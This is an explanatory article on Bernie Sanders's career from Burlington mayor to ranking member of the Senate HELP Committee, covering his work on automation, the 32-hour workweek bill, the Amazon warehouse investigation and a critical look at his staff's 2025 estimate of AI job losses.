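# Bernie Sanders: political career and how AI reached the Senate HELP Committee

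## Sanders's career from Burlington to the HELP Committee

Bernard "Bernie" Sanders (born September 8, 1941) is an American politician who has represented Vermont in the US Senate since 2007. He was previously mayor of Burlington, the state's largest city, for eight years and a member of the House of Representatives for sixteen. He has served in Congress longer than any other independent. Sanders calls himself a democratic socialist, caucuses with the Democrats in the Senate, and ran for their presidential nomination in 2016 and 2020, finishing second both times. He became chair of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (the HELP Committee) in 2023 and its ranking member, the senior senator on the minority side, in January 2025. He has done his best-known work on artificial intelligence as ranking member, bringing to it much older concerns about wages, unions, trade,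 the price of health care and the concentration of wealth.

### Vermont, 1972–1989

Sanders lost his first four elections badly. As a candidate of Liberty Union, a small party that grew out of the antiwar movement, he took 2.2 percent in a special Senate election and 1.1 percent for governor in 1972, 4.1 percent for the Senate in 1974, and 6.1 percent for governor in 1976. He quit the party the next year. His prospects changed when Richard Sugarman, a friend who taught at the University of Vermont, showed him a ward-by-ward breakdown of the 1976 vote. Sanders had won about 12 percent in Burlington, twice his statewide share.

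In 1981 Sanders ran for mayor of Burlington as an independent, spent about $4,000, and beat the Democratic incumbent, Gordon Paquette, by 4,030 votes to 4,020. Eleven of the thirteen city council members opposed him. They fired his secretary, rejected nearly all of his appointments and overrode his vetoes. Sanders sued over the appointments and lost. His allies then ran for the council, and in 1982 they won enough seats to bring his side to five, enough to sustain his vetoes. His side never held more than six seats, so he governed by bargaining for the rest of his time as mayor. He won three more terms.

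Burlington sued its cable television company and won lower rates, and was the first city in the country to fund community-trust housing, in which a nonprofit keeps the land to keep the homes on it affordable. Sanders also walked a picket line with striking machine workers in 1983. His loyalty to unions could put him at odds with his allies. When peace activists planned to blockade a General Electric plant that made guns for use in Central America, Sanders sided with the unionized workers, though he was a loud critic of US policy there. "Not everybody has the luxury of choosing where they are going to work," he said.

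### The House, 1991–2007

Sanders finished third in the 1986 race for governor and narrowly lost the 1988 race for Vermont's only House seat. He won the seat in 1990 with 56 percent of the vote to 39.5 percent for the Republican incumbent, Peter Smith, becoming the first independent to win a House election since 1952. In his first year he annoyed potential allies by accusing both parties of working for the wealthy, but he also co-founded the Congressional Progressive Caucus, made up mostly of liberal Democrats, and chaired it for eight years.

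Sanders differed most from the leaders of both parties on trade. He voted against the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993 and against permanent normal trade relations with China in 2000, arguing that companies would use open borders to replace American workers with cheaper ones. He later made much the same argument about machines. In 2005 he introduced a bill to revoke China's trade status, which drew 71 co-sponsors but never reached the floor.

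Sanders had more success with smaller measures. High breast cancer rates in Vermont led him to sponsor a 1992 bill for registries of cancer cases. Senator Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, introduced a companion bill, and that version became law.

### The Senate and two presidential campaigns

Sanders won his Senate seat in 2006 with 65 percent of the vote and has held it since, most recently with 63 percent in 2024. He votes with the Democrats on procedural matters, and in exchange they give him the seniority and committee seats a Democrat would have. The seniority matters because the party's steering committee nominates committee chairs and the whole Democratic caucus then votes on them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rules Governing Senate Committee and Subcommittee Assignment Procedures*. Under this arrangement, Sanders has chaired the Veterans' Affairs Committee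 (2013–2015), the Budget Committee (2021–2023) and the HELP Committee (2023–2025).

In one of his two best-known acts of the Obama years, Sanders spoke on the Senate floor for eight hours and 34 minutes on December 10, 2010. He opposed a deal between President Obama and the Republicans to extend the Bush-era tax rates, including those on the highest incomes. "How many homes can you own?" he asked. The deal passed easily and became law a week later, but the speech brought Sanders a national audience, and a publisher released it as a book two months after he gave it.

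In 2014, after reports revealed that veterans' hospitals were hiding long waits for care, Sanders, as chair of the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee, negotiated a law with John McCain, an Arizona Republican, and Republicans in the House. Sanders got money for the veterans' health system to hire more doctors and nurses, and Republicans got a provision letting veterans who faced long waits or long drives see private doctors at public expense. He had made a similar bargain in 2009, when he secured $11 billion for community health centers in the Affordable Care Act, a law he thought too weak.

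In his first presidential campaign, in 2016, Sanders took the themes of his 2010 speech to a much larger public. Running against Hillary Clinton, he won 23 primaries and caucuses, 13.2 million votes and about 46 percent of the pledged delegates (those awarded in these contests). In 2020 he led the field after the early states, then fell behind Joe Biden as other candidates withdrew, and suspended his campaign on April 8. By then he had also begun to talk about automation.

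### How much of it became law

In a February 2020 debate, Biden said, "Bernie, in fact, hasn't passed much of anything." Roll Call's *Big talk, little walk from Sanders in the Senate* (2020) compared that claim with Sanders's record. Biden had a point about bills. Qiu (2016) found in *Bernie Sanders was the roll call amendment king from 1995 to 2007*, written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, that Sanders had introduced 324 bills in 25 years and that three had become law. Two named post offices in Vermont, and the third raised disability payments for veterans.

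However, few bills by any member of Congress become law. The Washington Times (2015), using a higher count of 353 bills, put Sanders's success rate at just under 1 percent. Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat with the same length of service, had eight laws from 376 bills. Clinton had three from 409, and one of hers also renamed a post office. Another flaw in counting by sponsor is that it credits only the member whose bill number ends up on the law. The 2014 veterans' law passed under a House bill number and the cancer registry law under Leahy's, so neither is among Sanders's three.

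Sanders's defenders point to amendments instead. His 2016 campaign claimed that he had passed more roll call amendments in a Republican Congress than any other member, and Qiu rated this true. Between 1995 and 2007, Sanders won 17 recorded votes on amendments in the House, one more than James Traficant, an Ohio Democrat. But most amendments pass by voice vote, and Traficant was far ahead when those are included. The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper, counted 42 adopted Sanders amendments in those years (Qiu counted 49) and found that only 18 became law. In 2005, for example, the House passed his amendment to stop the government from searching library and bookstore records under the Patriot Act, but negotiators removed it from the final bill.

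Some of the amendments that survived had real consequences. The Daily Beast's *What Bernie Sanders Really Got Done in His 29 Years in Congress* recounts that one from 2001 barred imports made with child labor. Working through amendments was sensible for an independent without a majority, and Sanders's record is better than Biden's remark suggests, though it consists of additions to other people's bills.

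Sanders's Senate years rate less well on academic scores. The Center for Effective Lawmaking, a joint project of scholars at Vanderbilt and the University of Virginia, scores members on fifteen measures of the bills they sponsor, how far those bills get and how substantial they are. The average score is 1.0, according to the center's directors (Volden and Wiseman, *Highlights from the New 117th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores*). The center also compares each score with what it expects from a member's seniority and party position. Sanders met or exceeded expectations in all eight of his House terms, but fell below them in four of his first six two-year Congresses in the Senate (Greenberg, 2020, *Is Bernie Sanders an ineffective lawmaker?*). For 2021–2023 he scored 0.20 (Washington Examiner, *Who are the congressional slackers?*), the lowest in the Democratic caucus (The Washington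 Times, 2023).

That last score is a limited guide to power because it measures sponsorship, and a good deal of power lies elsewhere. Both party leaders scored near the bottom. Mitch McConnell, who led the Senate Republicans in those years, scored 0.184, and Chuck Schumer, who led the majority and decided what came to a vote, scored 0.326. As Budget chair, Sanders helped steer the $1.9 trillion pandemic relief law of 2021 and the budget plan that was reduced, after long negotiation, to the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. That act let Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, bargain over some drug prices. Sanders voted for it, although he had wanted far more.

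Roll Call found that in every year Sanders had served in the Senate, he sided with the Democrats on at least 96 percent of the votes that split the parties. It also cited an index of bipartisan co-sponsorship on which only one senator since 1993 had a lower lifetime score than he did. His Senate office instead emphasized bipartisan deals, and its web page *Legislative Landmarks* quoted a journalist's praise for his "left-right coalitions," which he had formed mostly in the House.

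Sanders is also said to have moved his party, an effect that counting bills can't measure. "His goal was to shift people's views over decades," Josh Tauberer, the founder of the legislative database GovTrack, told Greenberg. There is decent evidence that he did. His 2013 bill for a single public health insurer had no Senate co-sponsors, while his 2017 version, Medicare for All, had 15. The 2016 Democratic platform adopted his call for a $15 minimum wage, although Clinton had campaigned on a federal minimum of $12. But when Sanders forced a Senate vote on $15 in March 2021, it failed 42 to 58, with eight members of his own caucus opposed, and the federal minimum was still $7.25 when he gave up the HELP chair in 2025. Medicare for All has never come to a vote in the full Senate.

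### What the HELP Committee controls

The Senate HELP Committee fits Sanders's program more closely than any other committee he has led. Its jurisdiction includes wages and hours, labor standards and statistics, workplace safety, labor disputes, public health, student loans and private pensions. It also covers the Food and Drug Administration, the National Institutes of Health and most federal employment law. The Finance Committee handles taxes and Medicare, so a large part of his agenda falls outside HELP's jurisdiction.

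A chair's main power is over the agenda. Under the Senate HELP Committee's *Rules of Procedure*, the chair calls extra meetings, presides, and takes approved bills to the full Senate. The chair must also approve every hearing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). A majority of the committee must still approve a bill, and the Senate majority leader largely decides whether it gets a floor vote.

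Subpoenas, which compel people to testify or hand over documents, also require a majority vote of the HELP Committee. Most Senate committees are less strict and let the chair issue them jointly with the ranking member or with that member's approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas*. The rules Sanders filed in February 2023 kept HELP's vote requirement (Congressional Record, *Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Rules of Procedure*, 2023). His majority was eleven to ten, so a single defection could block a subpoena unless a Republican voted for it.

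The ranking member has a staff, a right to see the majority's reports before publication, and advance notice of most subpoenas. The minority can also insist on its own witnesses for at least one day of any hearing, but it rarely has to because chairs normally invite some of them anyway. The chair still sets the date and format, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2015). The minority cannot force a hearing. Three members may ask for a special meeting, but if the chair refuses, only a majority of the committee can require one, according to the Service's *Senate Rules Affecting Committees* (2018).

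### Sanders as chair, and after

Sanders used the chairmanship mostly to question chief executives. Howard Schultz, who had built Starbucks into a global chain, at first declined to discuss the company's response to a union drive. Sanders scheduled a vote on a subpoena, and the day before the vote, Schultz agreed to appear. At the hearing, on March 29, 2023, Schultz denied that Starbucks had broken the law, although judges at the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces union rights, had already ruled against the company in several cases. Workers at nearly 300 stores had voted to unionize, but none had a contract, and the hearing did not lead to one.

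Drug prices took up more of his time. In 2023 the committee questioned the head of Moderna over a plan to quadruple the price of its Covid vaccine, then the heads of the three main insulin makers. In early 2024 the chiefs of Johnson & Johnson and Merck agreed to testify only after Sanders scheduled another subpoena vote. The clearest result came, without any hearing, from an investigation of the four big inhaler makers that Sanders and three Democratic colleagues opened in January 2024. By the end of March, three of the companies had promised to limit what patients pay to $35 a month. This was a gain for people with asthma, but the limits were company policy and could be reversed.

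Sanders had less success passing legislation. He and Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, got the committee to approve a bill to expand community health centers and train more primary care workers, but it did not become law. Sanders's bill for a 32-hour workweek had a hearing in March 2024 but did not become law either.

Bill Cassidy of Louisiana has chaired the committee since Republicans took the Senate in January 2025, with twelve Republicans to eleven members on the Democratic side. When Sanders wanted the heads of the largest health insurers to testify, his Senate office announced that he and Ron Wyden, the ranking member on Finance, were calling on committee leaders to hold the hearings. Two years earlier Sanders could have scheduled one himself, and he will probably be able to again in 2027. In the meantime he still has investigators and a platform, and his staff can publish a minority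 staff report without Cassidy's approval. Such a report carries the ranking member's name, but the committee as a whole has not adopted it.

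## Who should gain from automation: Sanders and the rival answers, 2019-2024

Sanders had a position on automation well before he led the HELP Committee. In the 2019 contest for the Democratic presidential nomination, he and Andrew Yang, a former technology entrepreneur, agreed that machines threatened a great many jobs but disagreed about what the government owed the people who lost them. Sanders proposed giving those people jobs, while Yang proposed paying every American adult $1,000 a month, a version of universal basic income (a regular cash payment with no work condition).

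### A job or a monthly payment

"People want to work," Sanders said in an August 2019 interview with Hill.TV (The Hill, 2019), and he thought there was plenty for them to do. Under his jobs guarantee, a government promise of a paid job to anyone who wants one, people would look after children and the elderly, teach, and rebuild infrastructure. The country would gain useful work that private employers don't pay enough people to do. A guaranteed job would also come closer to replacing a lost wage than Yang's payment of $12,000 a year, which is less than a third of a $40,000 salary.

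Yang replied on Twitter that Sanders was ignoring what people would do with the money, according to The Hill's *Yang fires back at Sanders over universal basic income* (2019). They would spend it locally, he said, which would create hundreds of thousands of jobs, and it would "recognize and reward" the care that people already give at home. He added that not everyone wants to work for the government. The point about care is the hardest for Sanders to answer. A woman nursing her father is already working, but a jobs guarantee would pay her only if she took a different job. Giving people cash also means the government doesn't have to create suitable jobs in every town. But with roughly 250 million adults, Yang's plan would cost about $3 trillion a year before any savings, and most of that would go to people who had not lost a job.

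At a debate in Ohio that October, a moderator asked Sanders whether he was promising a job to each of the tens of millions of Americans who might lose theirs. "Damn right we will," he said, and estimated that rebuilding roads, bridges and water systems could employ 15 million people. That is short of tens of millions, and many laid-off cashiers couldn't or wouldn't do construction work. Care work and teaching would have had to absorb the rest.

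Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts senator and another candidate, disputed the premise and said the main cause of job losses was "bad trade policy." Yang blamed automation for the 300,000 manufacturing jobs that Ohio had lost. The Alliance for American Manufacturing, which campaigns for American-made goods, agreed with Warren. It pointed out that factory employment had held steady for decades and then collapsed after 2001, when productivity growth was slowing. If robots had caused the collapse, productivity growth should have sped up. This is a good argument about the past, but it doesn't establish what later machines will do. Sanders, a longtime opponent of trade deals, could accept either explanation.

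He also said in the August interview that it was "not a bad thing" if machines let people work 20 hours a week instead of 40, so long as nobody cut their salaries in half. He came back to this idea as chair of the HELP Committee.

### The robot tax

Sanders's 2019 campaign said he would cut tax breaks for companies that replaced employees with robots and make large companies give workers more board seats and a say in decisions about automation. In his February 2023 book, *It's OK to Be Angry About Capitalism*, he argued for higher taxes on companies that use robots in place of people (Bove, 2023, *Bernie Sanders sides with Bill Gates*). Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates had called for such a tax in 2017. He argued that companies would still benefit after paying it because automation would save them so much time and money.

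The case for the tax is that wages bring in income and payroll taxes while a machine that does the same work brings in neither, so the tax system encourages employers to choose the machine. The job losses can also be large. Bove cites a 2020 estimate that each robot added in manufacturing destroyed 3.3 jobs nationwide.

Economists usually object that the tax would discourage investment. A company buys a robot when it expects the robot to save more than it costs. If the government raises the cost, companies will skip the robots that would have saved them only a little, and output per worker will grow more slowly. That growth makes higher wages or shorter hours possible in the long run, so a robot tax could shrink the gains that Sanders wanted workers to share. Gates's reply works for a machine that saves a lot of money but not for one that barely covers its cost. It is also hard to decide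 what counts as a robot. A mechanical arm on a car assembly line clearly does, but a self-checkout machine or accounting software is harder to classify.

Sanders seemed open to alternatives to the tax. He told CBS that it was "one way to do it" and that the larger question was whether the working class or "just the billionaire class" would benefit.

### Others take up AI on the committee

Sanders chaired the HELP Committee, but other members took up AI first. On September 6, 2023, Bill Cassidy, then the ranking member, published the committee Republicans' white paper, *Exploring Congress' Framework for the Future of AI*. He argued that a single sweeping law would stifle innovation and might entrench the leading companies. He compared AI to software, which has no federal department of its own. Regulators oversee software wherever people use it, including in power plants, airplanes and X-ray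 machines. Cassidy therefore wanted Congress to adapt existing laws and write new ones only where those fail.

Cassidy thought that the Food and Drug Administration's rules for developing drugs could mostly handle AI, but that its rules for medical devices might need updating. The agency reviews a device at a single point in time, and an AI device may keep changing after approval. The paper also covered employers' use of AI to hire, manage and promote people, in which Cassidy saw both benefits and risks, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senate Whitepaper Addresses AI in the Workplace* (2023).

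This is a sensible way to catch a faulty product, but it helps less with the job losses that worried Sanders, because a product that is legal and works perfectly can still put people out of work.

Two subcommittees then held three hearings on AI, and the transcripts do not list Sanders as present at any of them. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat and former businessman, chaired the two hearings on work. He opened the first, on October 31, 2023, by saying he hoped to show that there was "nothing to be afraid of," according to the Senate HELP Committee's *AI and the Future of Work* (2024). He said people call a plumber because the plumber knows what to do with a wrench, not because a wrench is hard to use. He expected AI to be a similar tool and wanted workers trained to use it. Mike Braun of Indiana, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, feared that Congress would stifle the technology,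 but he was struck that its own makers were warning about it.

Hickenlooper returned to training at the second hearing, on September 25, 2024. He promoted the Lifelong Learning Act, a bill he had introduced with senators from both parties to invest in training for current and future workers. According to the Senate HELP Committee's *Reading the Room* (2025), he also acknowledged that some employers were reluctant to pay for training because AI was changing so fast that the lessons might soon be useless. A bigger worry is that training helps only if there is a job to train for. Hickenlooper thought most jobs would survive as some mix of human and machine work. If he was right, training is a good part of the answer, but it does much less for people whose employers need fewer workers.

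The most concrete evidence of harm came from the health care hearing on November 8, 2023, chaired by Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who helps older people in Wisconsin, described an 81-year-old client named Jim who went into a rehabilitation facility after pneumonia. His doctors prescribed at least 30 days of therapy. His insurer relied on software that predicted he would need 14.2 to 17.8 days, and the insurer sent a denial on day 16. Jim went home on day 25 because he feared the bills, and his family eventually won on appeal, according to the Senate HELP Committee's *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale* (2024).

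The contractors that run the software argue that it is only a guide and that people make the final decisions. Huberty replied that those people had ignored medical records stating that Jim was not safe to go home. Her agency used to see one or two such denials a year and now saw one or two a week. She inferred that hundreds of thousands of people nationally had been wrongfully denied, but one agency's clients are limited evidence for a national estimate.

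Markey said health systems were talking about replacing staff with AI instead of paying to keep them. Keith Sale, a physician and executive at the University of Kansas Health System, answered that there was a shortage of nurses and that his own nurse would be glad to be rid of the paperwork.

### The 32-hour workweek

On March 14, 2024, Sanders took his question of who should gain from automation to the full committee and introduced a bill for a 32-hour workweek. He presented the bill as a way for workers to share in the productivity gains from AI and automation, according to the Senate HELP Committee's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Enact a 32-Hour Workweek*. The main federal labor standards law requires employers to pay eligible workers time and a half after 40 hours a week. The U.S. Senate's *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act* (2024) would lower that threshold to 38 hours in the first year,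 36 in the second, 34 in the third and 32 after that. People could still work longer at the overtime rate. Employers would also owe time and a half after eight hours in a day and double pay after twelve, and they could not cut weekly pay or benefits because of the change.

At the hearing recorded in the Senate HELP Committee's *Workers Should Benefit from New Technology and Increased Productivity* (2024), Sanders said that the Senate had last held a hearing on this subject in 1955. He quoted Walter Reuther, the head of the United Auto Workers, who had testified that year that automation "can and should make possible a 4-day work week." Reuther had also called shorter hours a "shock absorber" for the transition. Yet the standard week was still 40 hours, as it had been since 1940. Sanders asked "who benefits from the exploding technology," the wealthiest people or workers who were falling behind.

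Some of the numbers were unreliable. Juliet Schor, a Boston College sociologist who testified for the bill, said that American productivity had risen by 400 percent since 1950. Her footnote gives output per hour as $22 in 1950 and $83 in 2022, in constant dollars, a rise of about 277 percent. That increase is still enormous, and the argument doesn't depend on the difference.

There was more disagreement about whether workers had missed out on the gains. Sanders said that, after inflation, the average worker earned almost $50 a week less than 50 years earlier. Roger King, a lawyer for the HR Policy Association, which represents personnel chiefs at large companies, presented a chart in which productivity and compensation had risen together for decades. They disagreed partly because compensation includes benefits, so when an employer spends more on health insurance, only King's measure rises.

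Cassidy objected to the cost, saying the bill would force employers to pay "at least an extra 25 percent per hour." The figure comes from paying 40 hours' wages for 32 hours of work, since 40/32 is 1.25. In King's example, a worker on $20 an hour earns $800 in a 40-hour week. Earning the same $800 in 32 hours would require $25 an hour. Under the bill's gradual schedule, the hourly rate would rise from $20 to $21.05, then $22.22, $23.53 and finally $25.

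What this does to an employer depends on how much work gets done in the shorter week:

| How the employer responds | Weekly cost | Change from $800 |
|---|---|---|
| The worker does the same work in 32 hours | $800 | none |
| Someone else covers the other 8 hours at $25 | $1,000 | up 25% |
| The same worker covers them as overtime at $37.50 | $1,100 | up 37.5% |

The employer breaks even only if output per hour rises by 25 percent. Cassidy predicted that companies that fell short would raise prices, send jobs abroad or automate. He had seen machines taking orders at a McDonald's in Spain, and he asked Schor why higher labor costs would not have the same effect in the United States. She replied that people in her trials got five days' work done in four, so their employers had no reason to replace them.

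That is a good answer for an office that can cut its meetings, but not for an assembly line, which, as King pointed out, may run at the same speed however rested the workers are. Hospitals have a different problem because many nurses work three 12-hour shifts a week, and the bill's daily rule would make 12 of those 36 hours overtime.

Jon Leland, an executive at the crowdfunding company Kickstarter who testified for the bill, also gave Cassidy's prediction some support. He said that Kickstarter's customer support teams had "invested in additional automation" to fit their work into four days. But Kickstarter gave its employees the saved time as a day off, with no cut in pay, which is roughly what Sanders wanted everywhere.

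Sanders drew on Reuther, who expected shorter hours to cushion the effect of automation by making employers hire more people. But if everyone finishes the same work in four days, as Schor reported, employers have no need to hire. A company will struggle to both keep its costs down and spread its work among more people.

Cassidy asked for a bipartisan hearing on AI and the economy instead, and King supported him. King agreed that workers should share in the "AI wealth dividend," but he wanted the market to distribute it. Sanders answered that the market had been doing so for 50 years, and that $50 trillion had moved from the bottom 90 percent to the top 1 percent. He acknowledged to King that his bill "probably will not be passing tomorrow."

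### What the four-day trials showed

Schor had been studying six-month trials, beginning in 2022, in which companies moved to a four-day week without cutting pay. Her team surveyed more than 3,600 employees before and after the change, and all 26 of its measures of well-being improved. In the United States and Canada, 69 percent of employees were less burned out. Of 202 companies worldwide, 91 percent were still on the new schedule at least a year later. Well-being improved most among the employees who cut their hours most, as one would expect if the shorter hours were responsible.

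However, all of these companies had volunteered. Liberty Vittert, a data scientist at Washington University in St. Louis who testified against the bill, argued that the companies that sign up are the ones that already have hours to waste. Schor's sample did lean toward such companies. Most were white-collar, 8 percent were in construction or manufacturing, and 1 percent were restaurants. The results she presented had no control group, though she had begun adding one. She also had no common measure of productivity, so her case on productivity relied largely on self-reports from employees and companies. Revenue rose by an average of 30 percent, but growing companies may be more willing to experiment.

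Vittert drew her counterexamples from larger-scale cuts in working hours. She said that French workers were no happier seven years after the government cut the standard week from 39 hours to 35, and that Iceland had to spend almost $30 million more a year on health care staff after its experiment. The Icelandic cost is unsurprising, since patients need care at all hours.

The trials are decent evidence that many willing companies can make a four-day week work, but they provide little evidence about unwilling ones, and Cassidy was happy for companies to try it voluntarily. In *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act*, Sanders promoted the bill by saying that gains from AI could give 28 percent of American workers a four-day week within a decade, but the bill would have applied the new standard to eligible workers across the economy in about four years. Still, voluntary change had left the standard week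 where it was in 1940, and neither Cassidy nor King explained why AI would shorten it when earlier technology had not.

### Work rates at Amazon

Technology also affects people who keep their jobs, because it can help employers set and enforce the pace of work. In December 2024, near the end of Sanders's time as chair, the committee's majority staff published the results of an 18-month investigation of Amazon's warehouses. The company recorded 30 percent more injuries than the warehousing average in 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Fosters Unsafe Warehouses, Sanders Investigation Finds* (2024). The investigators blamed the speed Amazon demanded. O'Donovan and Gurley, in *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*, quote the charge that workers were under "the constant pressure of a surveillance system."

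The investigators relied mostly on interviews with nearly 500 current and former workers, according to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*. Workers who agree to talk to a Senate investigation may have had worse experiences than their colleagues. The investigators had better evidence from Amazon itself, where at least two internal studies had linked the speed of work to injuries. Company leaders still rejected internal advice to relax the rates, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Ignored Its Own Worker Safety Studies, Senate Report Says* (2024).

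Amazon called the main premise "fundamentally flawed" and said that Sanders's staff had twisted information the company volunteered in order to support a false narrative. It also said it was proud of its progress on safety. The comparison with the industry average cannot show by itself that speed caused the extra injuries, but Amazon's own studies are harder to dismiss. If those studies were right, the company was gaining output from a faster pace that injured some of its workers.

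## Whether AI will replace 100 million jobs: the 2025 staff report and hearing

Sanders had argued for years about who should gain from automation without saying how many jobs it might take. On October 6, 2025, his minority staff on the Senate HELP Committee estimated in *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs within ten years.

### Pay since 1973

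The staff began with pay, writing that since 1973 output per hour had risen by 150 percent and corporate profits by more than 370 percent, while the average worker's weekly wage had fallen by nearly $30 after inflation. They expected the gap to widen as companies turned to "artificial labor," the staff's term for AI and automation used in place of employees. A factory worker who lost a job to a machine could once retrain as a programmer, but that retraining won't help if software also does the programming.

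*Bernie Sanders' Worker Dystopia* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants faster automation, fairly objects that the staff compared total profits with average wages. A growing workforce raises total profits without raising the average wage. But ITIF's own figure, a 649 percent rise in total wages since 1982, is no better. It evidently includes inflation, because the whole economy only about tripled in real terms over those years. The staff's wage measure also leaves out benefits, the same omission that had divided Sanders and Roger King at the 2024 hearing.

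The staff had better support from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. They attributed 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the US wage structure over four decades to falling relative pay among groups of workers who did routine tasks in fast-automating industries. Schor (2025), the sociologist who had testified for the 32-hour week, summarized another of their findings for the committee. Machines displace people from some tasks, but new kinds of work also appear in which people have the advantage. These two effects roughly balanced from 1947 to 1987, but after that displacement was much larger.

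ITIF replied that technology has not directly created more jobs than it eliminated in any decade since 1850. It argued that joblessness did not keep rising because people spent the savings on other things, which created work elsewhere. Both accounts can be true, since unemployment was lower in 2016 than in 1987, after three decades in which displacement had exceeded the creation of new kinds of work. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore give Sanders good evidence that automation hurts the pay of the people it displaces, but not that total employment will collapse. A Carnegie Endowment paper on the AI jobs debate lists Acemoglu among "the patient" rather than "the alarmed."

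### How the staff reached 97 million

The estimate starts from O*NET, a federal database of what people do in each occupation. It lists 15,638 detailed tasks across 774 occupations. Of these tasks, 11,905 are core and 3,733 are supplemental. The minority staff asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, what AI and machines could do with each task within ten years. The possible answers were no automation, automation with a person in the loop, partial automation, and full automation.

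The staff combined these ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks double. They converted the score into a percentage of employees displaced, multiplied that by the number of people in the occupation in 2023, and added up the results.

The estimate depends on how the staff converted the model's ratings into a share of jobs, but they gave neither the value of each rating nor the formula for that conversion. Imagine an occupation with two core tasks, each weighted double, and one supplemental task. The model rates one core task fully automatable, the other partly automatable, and the supplemental task not automatable at all. If partial automation counts as half, the score is (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 5, or 60 percent. If only full automation counts, it is 40 percent. Neither score measures how many workers an employer would lay off. Pethokoukis (2025), in *Bernie Sanders'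 misguided AI jobs panic*, called this part of the method "fuzzy" and guessed that the staff had treated the share of tasks as the share of workers.

The later steps are easier to check. The staff expected 3,310,372 fast food and counter jobs to go, or 89 percent. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a workforce of about 3.7 million, of whom only about 400,000 would remain. The same calculation works for other rows of the staff's table:

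| Occupation | Jobs replaced | Share replaced | Implied workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast food and counter workers | 3,310,372 | 89% | 3.7 million |
| Customer service representatives | 2,462,167 | 83% | 3.0 million |
| Home health aides | 1,574,601 | 40% | 3.9 million |
| Registered nurses | 1,309,563 | 40% | 3.3 million |
| Heavy truck drivers | 1,031,940 | 47% | 2.2 million |
| Accountants and auditors | 992,214 | 64% | 1.6 million |
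| Personal care aides | 973,098 | 25% | 3.9 million |

The two rows for aides appear to count the same people twice. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a single employment figure, close to 3.9 million, for home health and personal care aides together, and the staff seems to have applied it to each occupation separately. The error would add at least about a million jobs to the total. This is small beside 97 million, but it makes the seven-digit precision hard to trust.

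Rinehart (2025), in *Senator Sanders' AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality*, puts the American workforce at 170 million, so the staff's total is about 57 percent of all jobs. If none of those people found other work, unemployment would be more than double the rate in the worst year of the Great Depression. The staff did not predict that, but they also did not estimate how many new jobs would appear.

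### From automatable tasks to lost jobs

Even when a machine can do a task, an employer will automate it only if the machine costs less than the worker, and the company has to reorganize around it, which can take years. The effect on jobs also depends on demand. If software does half of an accountant's tasks, a firm might employ half as many accountants, or it might cut its prices and serve more clients with the same staff. Rinehart, who works at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, complained that the staff's model accounted for little of this.

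Estimates from the consulting firm McKinsey show how much these steps can matter. The staff quoted its 2023 finding that AI could automate activities that take up 60 to 70 percent of employees' time. Yet *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), estimated that the economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. It also estimated that about 11 million workers (6 to 16 million) might have to leave declining occupations. Only about one in seven of these workers could move with little or no retraining, and more than 70 percent of the declining employment is in the bottom two-fifths of the wage scale.

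GPT-4.1's ratings are also estimates rather than measurements. The model was trained on text that included many confident predictions about automation, and it had no data on what a kitchen robot will cost in 2035. The staff did not report checking its answers against expert ratings or past changes in employment.

Earlier forecasts give some reason for caution. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford put 47 percent of American jobs at high risk of automation. ITIF pointed out that employment of insurance underwriters, whom they had placed at the highest risk, grew by 16.4 percent through 2021, while employment of recreational therapists, whom they had ranked safest, fell by 8.9 percent. Two occupations are weak evidence, and Frey and Osborne had estimated risk without giving a firm date. Rinehart's more damaging point was that a small change in method had moved such estimates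 from 47 percent of jobs to 9 percent.

Some attempts to make the number look small are also weak. Rinehart compared it with the 480 to 720 million times that Americans will normally leave a job over a decade. But a restaurant usually replaces a waiter who quits, and the staff were counting jobs that disappear. ITIF used a better comparison, the roughly 6 percent of workers who lose their jobs each year when employers downsize or close, but applied it to a milder worldwide forecast from Goldman Sachs. Six percent of 170 million workers is about 10 million people a year, and the staff's estimate averages 9.7 million, so if the staff were right, AI would roughly double the normal rate of job loss.

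Sanders also had critics on the left. In *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom*, Muldowney (2025) supported many of his remedies but objected that the staff had consulted a chatbot and quoted technology executives without interviewing any workers facing replacement. The omission is strange because Sanders's investigators had interviewed nearly 500 Amazon workers a year earlier.

The staff acknowledged that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and that their analysis had "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT." They called the result one possible future, in which companies push ahead aggressively. But they put "Nearly 100 Million" in the subtitle, and far more people saw that number than saw the caveats.

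### What companies told investors

The staff also read company filings and transcripts of investor calls, which are better evidence of what employers intend. JPMorgan Chase expected headcount in its operations division to fall by about 10 percent over five years while the business grew by more than 25 percent. UPS handled the same volume of packages in late 2024 as a year earlier with three million fewer hours of work. Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, promised customers savings of 24 to 40 percent on driver costs.

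Other examples needed more care. In their summary, the staff quoted UnitedHealth as expecting that AI "will direct over half of our calls." The full sentence ends "to the best resource," so the company was talking about routing calls, a much smaller job than answering them. The staff also included Amazon's prediction that AI would shrink its corporate workforce, but left out its statement that it would need more people for other types of jobs. They set such statements beside layoffs that had other possible causes, such as Amazon's 27,000 layoffs, which began in 2022, before generative AI was in wide use.

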